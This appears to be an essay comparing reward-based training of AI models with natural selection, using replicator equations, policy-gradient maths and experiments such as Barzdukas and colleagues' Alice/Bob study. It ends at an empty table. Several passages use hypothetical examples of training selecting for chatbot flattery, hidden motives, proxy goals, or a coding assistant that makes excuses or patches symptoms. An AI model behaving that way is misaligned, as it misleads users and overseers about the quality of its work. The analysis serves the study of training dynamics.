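# Learning from reward as natural selection: where the comparison holds, where it fails, and what is selected

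## Reinforcement learning and natural selection compared

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring its actions and using a fixed rule to adjust the machine so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In natural selection, heritable traits spread through a population because their bearers leave more descendants than others do. In both processes, something varies, and the variants that do better become more common. Psychologists noticed this likeness in animal learning long before anyone trained a computer this way. People who build or study AI systems now rely on it when they say that training "selects for" honest answers, flattery, or some hidden motive. How much we can conclude about a trained system from such a claim depends on how far the likeness goes, and judging that requires a fairly exact account of both processes.

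### A learner with two levers

A simple example is a machine that can pull either of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, but nothing in the machine encodes this at the start. The machine has a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. At first, each lever has a probability of one half. Learning changes the policy's adjustable numbers, called parameters. This policy has two, one preference for each lever, while a large language model has billions.

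Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) set out the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*. The environment puts the learner in a state, the learner uses its policy to pick an action, and the environment gives it a reward and a new state. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, and the value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The lever machine has one state and makes one pull per attempt, so its return equals its reward. A cook who tastes the dish only at the end has a harder problem, because any step of the recipe might have spoilt it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

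The simplest rule for updating a policy directly goes by the name REINFORCE:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size, R for the reward (or the return, in longer tasks), and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would most increase the log-probability of the action just taken. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the policy's average score in that state, so R − b estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better it scored than that average. The update makes the action more probable if it scored better than usual and less probable if it scored worse, and the parameters move further when the gap is bigger.

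Suppose both preferences start at 0, each lever's probability is proportional to e raised to its preference, α is 0.4 and b is 0.5. The machine pulls left and gets a reward of 1, an advantage of 0.5. The update raises the left preference by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 and lowers the right one by the same amount, so the probability of a left pull rises from 50% to about 55%. If the machine had pulled right, it would have got 0, an advantage of −0.5, and the update would also have raised the probability of a left pull to about 55%.

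With no baseline (b = 0), the outcome is more erratic. A left pull raises the probability of choosing the left lever to about 60%, and a right pull changes nothing, although the average change in the preferences is the same as before. The policy's expected reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all actions, and its gradient equals the average of R(a) ∇ log π(a) over the actions the policy takes. Each update is therefore a noisy sample of a step up this gradient. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action does not change the average update, because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π(a) zero.

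Methods used to train language models add a lot to this rule, such as limits on how far one update can move the policy, but they keep its core, in which R multiplies the change to the parameters. The rule works whether or not the policy ever receives R as an input.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited short statement of what natural selection requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. His paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) lists three conditions: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. Lewontin writes that the population will change while these conditions hold.

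The conditions are deliberately general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. The individuals don't have to be organisms either. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which bare RNA molecules evolved. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

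Natural selection can act on molecules, so it may also act on lever pulls. In the usual mapping, variation is the range of the machine's actions, with left pulls on some attempts and right pulls on others. Fitness is advantage, which is how an action's reward compares with the average. Left pulls score above average, so they become more likely. Heredity corresponds to the parameters persisting from one attempt to the next, so that rewarding a left pull now makes left pulls more likely later.

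Some of the apparent obstacles to this mapping come from Lewontin's wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. Similarly, if pulling the left lever is rewarded today but not tomorrow, today's rewards still make the machine more likely to pull left. Unlike some authors, Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random. Selection can still occur when variation is biased towards what works, though it may then explain less of the result. So the fact that a learner's attempts are already good guesses does not by itself rule out selection.

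Reproduction is a more serious difficulty. A lever pull is over in a moment and has no offspring in any ordinary sense. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population of two types in which disease kills more of one type than of the other while nobody reproduces. The proportions shift, yet he thinks it largely right to deny that such culling alone is evolution by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* makes a similar distinction using the example of kindergarten children choosing among coloured candies. The children select, but this is not natural selection because the candies belong to no self-reproducing lineage.

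This objection seems to apply to the lever machine. When the machine pulled right and got nothing, its probability of pulling left rose by five percentage points although it had not pulled left, so the gain had no parent. A defender of the mapping can answer that later left pulls do descend from earlier ones, through the parameters those pulls changed, and that a share of probability behaves like a share of a population. In simple cases, the replicator equation, a formula from evolutionary theory for how such shares change, makes this answer exact. The answer is a good way to keep track of the probabilities, but it does not establish that anything has been copied.

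### From Thorndike to Skinner

The comparison began with the American psychologist Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats. He shut them in boxes that they could open by, for example, turning a button, and recorded how they learned to escape faster. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) summarized his findings as the law of effect. Under this law, of several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike already described the successful response as "selected".

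Thorndike argued that learning depends on the consequences of a response, not just on how often it is repeated. Stevenson Smith had proposed that repetition alone could fix the right habit, since an animal stops trying once it finds the response that works and so always performs that one. Thorndike replied with the case of an animal that has three possible responses, only one of them successful, and repeats each failure six times before trying another. The successful response ends the series at once, so it occurs only a third as often as either failure. If only frequency counted, the animal would get worse with practice. Something about the outcome must therefore favour the response that works. Differences in fitness play this role in Lewontin's scheme.

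Thorndike thought that the behavior learning selects from was shaped by inheritance rather than random. He wrote that a baby waves its legs for the same sort of reason that a chick pecks at a worm: its inherited nature connects that response with that situation. He also saw that what satisfies an animal can differ from what is good for its species, and gave overeating and alcohol as human examples.

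Donald Campbell, a psychologist, generalised the idea in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". To learn something new, a creature has to try things without knowing in advance which will work, and keep those that turn out well. In a passage that Cziko quotes in *Without Miracles*, Campbell called this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko concedes that this claim can be stated so that it is true by definition, but holds that it can also be stated so that evidence could count against it. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, later argued that explanation by variation and selection also applies outside biology, to any case where one thing has come to fit another. Describing a network's training in these terms is therefore not very informative without specifying how blind the variation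 was and what exactly the training retained.

B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist who studied how rewards shape what animals do, made the comparison a principle of explanation. Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, suggests that Skinner's 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior* may contain his earliest statement of it. Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, gives the mature version, which describes one "causal mode" at work on three levels: natural selection of species, operant conditioning (the strengthening of behaviour by what follows it) within an individual's life, and the evolution of cultures. Only operant conditioning is fast enough to watch from moment to moment.

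Skinner acknowledged that traits and customs pass from generation to generation, while reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it stays in the individual's repertoire. Operant conditioning therefore lacks an equivalent of reproduction. He also wrote that its physical basis had yet to be discovered. For an artificial learner, an engineer wrote the update rule, so the comparison with selection can be checked.

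Skinner explained behaviour by its past consequences, not by its purpose. On his account, a pigeon pecks because food followed pecking in the past, and future food plays no part in the explanation. If this account also held for neural networks, a network's history of reward would explain its behaviour without implying that it aims at reward or at anything else. But Skinner was arguing against explanation by inner purposes in general, and his account may be incomplete for a network that can represent future outcomes.

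### Three comparisons under one name

The claim that training selected for flattery in a chatbot may mean that, within one model, flattering answers earned more reward than blunt ones and so became more probable. As in the lever machine, but on a much larger scale, behaviours compete within one learner. Thorndike and Skinner drew this comparison with natural selection for animal learning. One could check the claim by looking at which answers the model produced during training, how they scored, and how their probabilities changed.

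The same words can also describe competition between whole models. A company trains several versions of the chatbot, tries them on users, keeps the version they like best and builds the next one from it. Lewontin's conditions apply much more easily here, because a model persists, anyone with the file can copy it exactly, and some versions have many successors while others have none. But choosing between versions doesn't change any of them, so if the favoured version flatters, it did so before anyone chose it. The choice explains why that version is in use, but not how it came to flatter. The company's record of which versions it kept, and why, would be evidence of this kind of selection.

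People who compare the two processes may also have human evolution in mind as a precedent. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and it produced animals that want food, sex and company, often in forms that do nothing for reproduction. Skinner mentions unhealthy foods and sexual behaviour unrelated to procreation, much as Thorndike had mentioned drink. By analogy, training that rewards pleasing answers might produce a system that wants something merely correlated with pleasing people. The strength of this inference depends on whether training shares the features of evolution that caused the mismatch in humans. Meeting Lewontin's conditions is neither necessary nor sufficient for REINFORCE to support the argument. The argument also depends on what training corresponds to. Evolution produced animals that themselves learn from reward, so training an AI might resemble the evolution of a species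 or the schooling of one animal whose tastes are already in place.

One practical reason to keep these levels apart is that selection can work in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which selection favours the mutant form among particles inside the cell but the normal form among whole moulds. Something similar could happen to the chatbot. Reward could make each model more flattering during training while the company keeps discarding the most flattering models. "Training selected for flattery" would then be true of the answers but false of the models. Skinner also warned that similar behaviour at two of his own three levels is no evidence of a common origin.

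Each comparison therefore needs its own test. The discussion starts with behaviours within one learner, because the learner's update rule can be compared with the equations of evolutionary theory. It then turns to competition among whole models, and finally to the precedent of human evolution.

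## When a reward update is a selection equation

A learner that pulls the left lever on 55% of its attempts resembles a population in which 55% of members always pull left. One form of reward training changes the learner's probabilities exactly as the replicator equation changes the shares of such a population. The simpler form in the lever example follows a different equation, and with three or more behaviours this difference can determine which behaviour dominates for most of a training run.

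### The replicator equation

Take a large population of several types whose offspring always resemble their parents. Type i has nᵢ members and a fitness fᵢ, meaning that nᵢ grows at the rate fᵢnᵢ. The whole population, N, then grows at the rate f̄N, where f̄ is the average fitness of its members. The share of type i is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. A ratio's proportional growth rate is that of its top minus that of its bottom, here fᵢ − f̄. Multiplying by the share itself gives the replicator equation:

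dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) derives the same equation from a model with discrete generations. If each member of type i leaves fᵢ offspring, the type's share of the next generation is xᵢfᵢ/f̄. Subtracting its current share, xᵢ, and shrinking the time between generations to zero gives the equation above divided by f̄. Because f̄ is the same for every type, dividing by it changes only the speed.

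Suppose a coding assistant, asked to fix a bug, makes an excuse in 90% of its attempts, patches the symptom in 9% and fixes the cause in 1%. Training gives these behaviours rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. The mean reward is 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.235. With reward as fitness in the replicator equation, excuses shrink at a proportional rate of 0.035, while patches grow at 0.265 and fixes to the cause grow at 0.765.

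The best behaviour grows fastest proportionally, however rare it is. With fixed rewards, the ratio of two behaviours' shares is multiplied by e^(d × t) over time t, where d is the difference in their rewards. Repairs overtake patches at about time 4.4 and excuses at about time 5.6. Patches never exceed 22% of attempts.

### One policy as a population

The assistant is a single system, so the word "share" needs some justification. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) gives the usual one. If every member of a population has one fixed action (a pure strategy), drawing a member at random and observing its action gives the same probabilities as sampling from a policy that mixes the actions in the population's proportions. A mixed policy can therefore represent an infinite population of pure strategists, and a change in the policy can represent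 a change in the population's make-up. The population has to be infinite for the shares to change smoothly, without jumps when one member dies or breeds.

This reading does not require the members to exist. The assistant contains no excuse-maker that survives from one attempt to the next. Nor is the equation specific to breeding in real populations. Bouteiller and colleagues note that large populations also follow it when nobody is born and individuals imitate the fittest. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this imitation, which requires seeing others' results, with reinforcement learning, which requires only the learner's own.

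### What ordinary gradient ascent does

The assistant's policy can work like the lever machine's, with a preference θᵢ for each behaviour and shares proportional to e raised to the preferences, a rule called softmax. The expected reward is r̄ = Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ. Raising θᵢ slightly increases xᵢ at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and reduces every other xⱼ at the rate xᵢxⱼ. Adding up the effects on expected reward gives the gradient:

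∂r̄/∂θᵢ = xᵢrᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, as Bouteiller and colleagues note. But it gives the rate of change of a preference in gradient ascent and of a share in the replicator equation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, accordingly describe the gradient as close to the replicator equation but not the same.

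One more step gives the shares. Adding the same amount to every preference changes nothing, so a share's proportional growth is the speed of its own preference minus the average speed of all the preferences, weighted by share:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − Σⱼ xⱼ²(rⱼ − r̄) ]

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) give the same equation in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* and point out the extra factor xᵢ inside the brackets. The factor appears because the learner samples its own behaviour. It seldom tries a rare action, so it seldom raises its preference for that action, however large the action's advantage.

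In the example, the three preferences change at rates of −0.0315, 0.0239 and 0.0077, and the weighted average of these rates is −0.0261. Subtracting that average from each rate gives the last column below.

| Behaviour | Share | Reward | Growth rate, replicator equation | Growth rate, softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | 0.90 | 0.2 | −0.035 | −0.005 |
| Patch | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.050 |
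| Repair | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.765 | 0.034 |

Under the gradient rule, the rare best behaviour grows more slowly than the more common second best. Most of its growth, 0.026 of the 0.034, comes from the falling preference for excuses rather than from its own reward. That fall adds the same amount to every alternative's growth rate, so a fourth behaviour with a reward of zero and a share of one in a million would grow at about 0.026, despite being the worst of the four. Under the replicator equation, it would shrink at 0.235.

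The lever machine could not show this because it has only two behaviours. One's gain is the other's loss, so the rules can differ only in speed. If x is the left lever's share and Δ is its reward minus the right lever's, x changes at rate x(1 − x)Δ under the replicator equation and 2[x(1 − x)]²Δ under the gradient rule. Both rules therefore increase x when the left lever gives more reward.

With three behaviours, a small difference at the start becomes a large one. Under the gradient equation, starting from the same shares and rewards, patches overtake excuses at about time 23 and rise to roughly 91% of attempts. Repairs do not overtake patches until about time 114, so stopping the run midway between those times would produce an assistant that mostly patches symptoms. The times depend on the learning rate, so comparing them between rules means little. The peak share of patches does not depend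 on it, and is roughly 91% under the gradient equation and 22% under the other rule.

### How the natural gradient restores the match

Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the preferences move, but equal changes in preference can change behaviour by quite different amounts. Adding 1 to the preference for repairs raises their share from 1% to 2.7%, while adding 1 to the preference for excuses raises theirs only from 90% to 96%. The natural gradient instead measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each parameter. For a softmax table, F has xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on its diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ everywhere else.

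Barzdukas and colleagues give the short derivation. Multiplying F by the list of rewards r produces, in position i, xᵢrᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ. This is the ordinary gradient again, so the gradient equals Fr. The natural gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by the inverse of F, and the two matrices cancel:

dθ/dt = F⁻¹(Fr) = r

Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding a constant to every preference leaves the probabilities alone. Formal treatments such as *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) use a pseudo-inverse, and the result then differs from r only by a constant that the softmax ignores. Each preference therefore rises at a speed equal to its behaviour's reward. A share's proportional growth is its own preference's speed minus the average, which is now rᵢ − r̄. Hence

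dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation with reward as fitness, and the derivation involves no approximation.

Harper and Safyan describe another rule, the projection dynamic, which measures distance between sets of shares in the ordinary Euclidean way. Each share changes at a rate equal to its fitness minus the unweighted average fitness. In the example, that average is 0.567, so the share of patches would shrink even though their reward is more than twice what the assistant typically receives. All of these rules follow the gradient of expected reward and differ only in how they measure the size of a step.

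### What "reward selects the fittest" leaves out

When people say that reward selects the fittest behaviour, they usually mean that the highest-scoring behaviour wins. Under the softmax gradient, this is true in the long run. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, with fixed behaviours and exact gradients, the share of every behaviour with less than the maximum reward eventually falls to zero. But training runs are finite, and the example shows how long a second-best behaviour can dominate first. To predict the outcome correctly, we need to know the update rule, the starting shares and the stopping time as well as the rewards.

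When several behaviours tie for the highest reward, their starting shares affect the outcome even in the limit. Under the replicator equation, two equally good kinds of repair keep their initial ratio forever. Barzdukas and colleagues show that under the softmax gradient, the kind that starts out more common steadily increases its lead, though they leave open whether it eventually replaces the other completely. If it ends up dominant, that is not evidence that it earned more reward.

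The ordinary softmax gradient can still be written as selection if we define a behaviour's fitness as the rate at which its preference changes, xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The shares then obey a replicator equation. Biologists are used to fitness that depends on how common a type is, and here being common magnifies whatever advantage or disadvantage a behaviour has. But the same redefinition works for any rule that changes softmax preferences smoothly, including one that lowers the preference for whatever scores best, so the equation's form tells us very little. The substantive claim is that fitness equals reward, which holds for the natural gradient but not for the ordinary one.

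### Neural Replicator Dynamics

In 2019, Hennes and colleagues turned this difference into a training method for games, where the best action changes as the opponent learns. An action that a learner has nearly abandoned may become the best one, and the extra factor xᵢ makes the learner slow to return to it.

They illustrated the problem with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned. With a tuned step size, the softmax gradient's regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. When the opponent switched, the learner's probability of playing tails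 was low and recovered slowly, and in the meantime the forfeit action gained probability, as the worthless fourth behaviour did above. They also tested Hedge, the replicator equation in discrete steps, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff and then rescales. Its regret stayed roughly constant.

Hedge works on tables, while large games need neural networks. The researchers' method, Neural Replicator Dynamics or NeuRD, changes one line of the standard update. If q(a) is the value of action a and v the policy's average value, the ordinary all-actions rule is

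θ ← θ + α Σₐ ∇π(a) [q(a) − v]

and NeuRD replaces the gradient of the probability π(a) with the gradient of the preference y(a):

θ ← θ + α Σₐ ∇y(a) [q(a) − v]

When each action has its own preference, that preference changes by the action's advantage, which gives the replicator equation. When a network produces the preferences, the method applies the natural gradient only at the final softmax and the ordinary gradient to everything below it. This avoids inverting a Fisher matrix for the whole network, which would take a lot of computation.

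Hennes and colleagues compared the two rules by how much the players could still gain by switching to their best replies. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, run from 100 random starting points, NeuRD's average policy kept approaching equilibrium while that of the softmax gradient stalled. The same happened when the payoffs changed every 1,000 iterations. In a table-based version of Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, NeuRD got closer to equilibrium sooner. Finally, the researchers tested small neural networks on Leduc, the even smaller Kuhn poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. They trained 40 random initialisations of each and reversed the sign of the rewards every 330,000 iterations. NeuRD converged faster and finished closer to equilibrium in all three games.

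These results are good evidence that the factor xᵢ has practical effects and that removing it helps a learner recover actions it had dropped. They are weaker evidence about training on a fixed task, since the researchers chose games and reward reversals that penalize slow recovery. The baseline was also a softmax gradient without the refinements practitioners normally add.

The same paper proves a theorem that the softmax gradient approximates the replicator equation, which seems to contradict the paper's main point. The proof computes where one replicator step would put the shares, then takes a single gradient step towards that target. This step is an ordinary policy gradient update, but it does not reach the target. For small steps, it supplies only a fraction xᵢ of the change in preference that behaviour i needs, which is one hundredth for the repairs in the example. The theorem shows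 that the two rules are related, but not that behaviours spread at the same rates under both.

### Later work on learning in games

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes three kinds of link between fields: identities, where two fields use different names for the same object; exact reductions, which a theorem supports; and structural analogies, which share a form but fail under conditions one can state. He complains that the literature often presents analogies as identities. By his standard, the natural gradient on a table corresponds exactly to replicator dynamics, while the ordinary softmax gradient is only analogous to them, and the analogy fails when there are more than two behaviours with unequal shares.

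*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits Bernasconi and colleagues with formally linking the softmax gradient to replicator dynamics in symmetric games. It also credits them with proving that evolutionarily stable strategies, which resist invasion by rare alternatives, are stable under the softmax gradient too. Two rules with the same stable point can still take very different paths to it.

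Rad, Filom and colleagues bring the analysis to language models. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines GRPO, a method that samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For a prompt with only good and bad answers, the share p of bad ones changes as

dp/dt = −α [p(1 − p)]² (A_good − A_bad)

where the last bracket is the gap in average advantage. The squared factor is the one that the softmax gradient produced for two levers. With a perfect checker, dividing by the standard deviation softens the power from 2 to 3/2, and the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to one over time squared. A replicator equation with a fixed gap would give a much faster, exponential fall. Among several kinds of correct answer, the analysis predicts that the one with the highest initial probability takes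 over.

Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection. Their term, "replicator-style", is about as strong a description as their equation supports. In their main experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python, with a checker they had deliberately made unreliable. Accuracy rose when the checker passed good programs more often than bad ones and fell when it did the reverse, as their equation predicts. But the replicator equation would predict the same reversal, so the experiment supports the sign of the effect much more than the particular powers of p in their equation.

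Other research studies populations of learners, in which both the individuals and the population change. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 softmax learners meeting at random in simple games, and compared ordinary policy gradient with a rule that also anticipates how the other player will learn. The payoffs were the same under both rules, but anticipation promoted cooperation in Stag Hunt, where hunting together is rewarded only if both players do it, and delayed it in Hawk-Dove, a game of conflict over food. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation very similar to the replicator equation for a whole population of learners. The theory gets each policy's fitness from the learning process, whereas standard models assume it. Both papers support the worked example's point that you cannot work out a behaviour's fitness from the reward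 table without knowing how the learner learns.

### Conditions for an exact match

The derivation from the natural gradient assumed a separate parameter for each behaviour. With separate parameters, raising the preference for repairs affects excuses and patches only by taking probability from them in proportion to their shares. In a neural network the same weights produce all three behaviours, so an update that changes the preference for one also changes the preferences for the other two.

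It also assumed very small steps. With larger steps, the natural gradient on a table still corresponds to selection, but in separate generations. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the update, in which each new share is proportional to the old share times e raised to the step size times the action's value. An action's number of offspring is then that exponential, not its value. In tasks that require a sequence of actions, each situation has its own equation of this kind, and an action's value there depends on what the policy does afterwards, so fitness changes as the rest of the policy learns. Momentum is a common addition that carries part of each update into the next. Harper and Safyan show that, when steps are small, a momentum of 0.9 makes the replicator equation run ten times faster along the same path. With larger steps, momentum can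 change the outcome, for instance by making the endless cycles of rock-paper-scissors converge or diverge.

The most demanding assumption is that the learner knows the average effect of every behaviour exactly. In practice, it estimates these averages from samples. To match the replicator equation on average, a sampled update has to weight each attempt by one over its probability. With a step size of 0.1, an exact natural gradient step would raise the share of repairs from 1% to about 1.08%. A step based on one sampled repair would raise the preference for repairs by 0.1 × 0.765/0.01 = 7.65 and their share to over 95%, while a sample of anything else would leave that preference unchanged. The exact and sampled updates change the preferences by the same amount on average, but no smooth equation describes a learner that moves in such large jumps.

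Larger batches reduce this noise but don't eliminate it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that random fluctuations in learning shrink with the square root of the batch size. The learners in the study estimate the value of each action and usually take the best one. This method differs from policy gradient but depends on samples in the same way. In simulations of Stag Hunt, learners that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when batches were smaller, although the payoffs had not changed. Chance can also move a small biological population from one stable state to another, and the replicator equation leaves that out too.

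## Where the behaviours that get rewarded come from

The replicator equation describes how the shares of existing types change. It cannot introduce a new type, because a type with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its fitness. In a biological population, new types arise by mutation and recombination. A learner gets its variants by sampling from its own policy, so what training can achieve depends partly on what the policy produces.

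REINFORCE multiplies the reward by a term for the action just taken, so it can't directly reinforce an action the learner never takes, however good that action would have been. Such an action can still gain probability when others lose it, but so can worthless ones. The limit is stricter in GRPO. If all eight answers sampled for a problem fail, each one's score equals the group's average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A coding assistant that repairs the cause of a bug in 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of producing no such repair in eight attempts. If it succeeded only once in a million attempts, training would need about a million attempts to find one repair to reward.

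Training by reward can be seen as selecting among behaviours the learner already had or as producing new ones. Researchers disagree about which view better describes language models, which are pretrained on huge amounts of human text before they are trained by reward.

### Blind variation and pretrained guesses

Variation is blind in Donald Campbell's sense when a variant's chance of appearing does not depend on whether it would work. Blind variants need not be equally likely, and some stretches of DNA mutate much more often than others. Mutation is still blind because, as a rule, an antibiotic does not make the particular mutation that would protect a bacterium more likely.

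This suggests testing whether a learner, before its first reward, succeeds more often than a process that ignores the problem would. The machine with two levers does not, because it pulls each lever half the time regardless of which one is rewarded. A pretrained language model clearly does. If it picked each word-piece at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing one particular answer 20 pieces long would be about one in 10⁹⁴. Even a process that wrote fluent mathematics without regard to the question would almost never be right. Yet *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no training by reward, solved 10% of a set of competition problems on a single attempt.

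Yue and colleagues think this head start both helps and limits the model. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch, but there are so many more possible texts than Go moves that a language model starting from nothing would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes success common enough to reinforce. But it also keeps the samples close to what the model already tends to write. Most departures are nonsense, which training penalizes, so the model has little chance to find a good strategy far from its starting point.

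A defender of Campbell could reply that the model's good guesses come from earlier trial and error by the people who wrote the text. That may be true, but then most of the blind search happened in human history, not in the training run. The rewards in the run would explain why correct answers became more frequent, but would explain much less about how the model came to produce any. This is Godfrey-Smith's point about biased variation.

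A pretrained model's guesses are informed by human text, but they are not necessarily guesses at what the trainer wants. Human text contains excuses and flattery as well as proofs, and the model can produce all of them.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which training by reward should do little except sort. Their idealised version contains N fixed policies. For each prompt x, it picks policy i with probability wᵢ and gives the answer y that this policy would give:

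π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Each πᵢ is a way of behaving across all prompts, such as answering chemistry questions and refusing history questions. Training changes the weight of each policy, not the policies themselves. The change in a policy's weight depends on rᵢ, its average reward on the training prompts, so its behaviour on any other prompt has no effect.

The weights follow the softmax gradient, so, as with single behaviours, the policies with the highest training reward win out in the end, and ties favour whichever started out more common. The effect on ties has a short proof. Let vᵢ be 1 divided by e raised to policy i's preference, so that a small v means a large weight. Under exact gradient ascent,

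dvᵢ/dt = −(rᵢ − r̄)/Z

where r̄ is the current average reward and Z is the sum of 1/v over all policies. The right-hand side differs between policies only through their rewards. Two policies with equal rewards therefore lose the same amount of v, and the difference between their values of v stays fixed. If they start at 1 and 2, the first policy has twice the weight of the second. Once each has lost 0.75, they stand at 0.25 and 1.25, and the first has five times the weight.

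To see whether a real network behaves like this, Barzdukas and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model. Each prompt was a multiple-choice science question labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They invented two characters, Alice and Bob, who each begin by giving a name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate 1,500 transcripts, which covered 375 questions with each character under each label. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time.

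The researchers then trained the model by reward on 480 questions, all under label A. They rewarded correct answers and gave no reward for the name. Over five runs, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B, although the questions under the two labels were the same. Training under label B instead selected for answering as Bob and reduced accuracy under label A to 0.

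The original Gemma had answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Training by reward brought accuracy under label A back to roughly that level, and probably taught the model little science. A third character who answered under both labels would have earned as much as Alice during this training, and the original Gemma behaved much like that. But fine-tuning had made this behaviour rare, and the rewards under label A did not favour it over Alice's. The collapse under label B therefore resulted from both the reward and the policies available at the start.

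If the share of Alice's answers doubled, accuracy under label A should have doubled too, but it did not. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to how they measured accuracy. They had the model always write its most probable answer (temperature 0), which turns a slight preference for one name into a certain choice. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, where the model samples according to its probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the mixture picture predicts.

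The pattern also appeared in Qwen, Llama and a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which went from 46% to 92% under the trained label and from 44% to zero under the other. Another version replaced the names with languages. One policy reasoned in English and answered only under label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only under label B. The researchers rewarded correct final answers under label B, regardless of language. Under label A, which was not trained, the share of Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%, and correct answers fell from 55% to 11%.

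In another version, the researchers dropped the labels and distinguished the two characters by type of task, with science questions for one and reading comprehension for the other. Rewarding reading comprehension raised accuracy on it from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on science from 37% to zero. Barzdukas and colleagues also show that models built on the same principle can keep failing outside the trained tasks through further rounds of training.

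These experiments are good evidence that reward can change which of several existing policies a network expresses, with large effects on prompts not used in training. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary models contain such policies. The researchers added Alice and Bob by fine-tuning, used small models and simple questions for most of the work, and found it hard to relax several of the setup's artificial features at once. They present the result as proof that this kind of failure can happen, and do not expect natural failures to resemble it closely.

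### The dispute over new abilities

Evidence about less artificial cases comes mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In this method, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. To find out whether a trained model can do anything its predecessor could not, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on a problem is p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

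1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 256 attempts will include at least one success about 92% of the time. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model succeeds, while pass@256 is closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. In one controlled run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, sampling eight answers to each, and tested it on 821 others:

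| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
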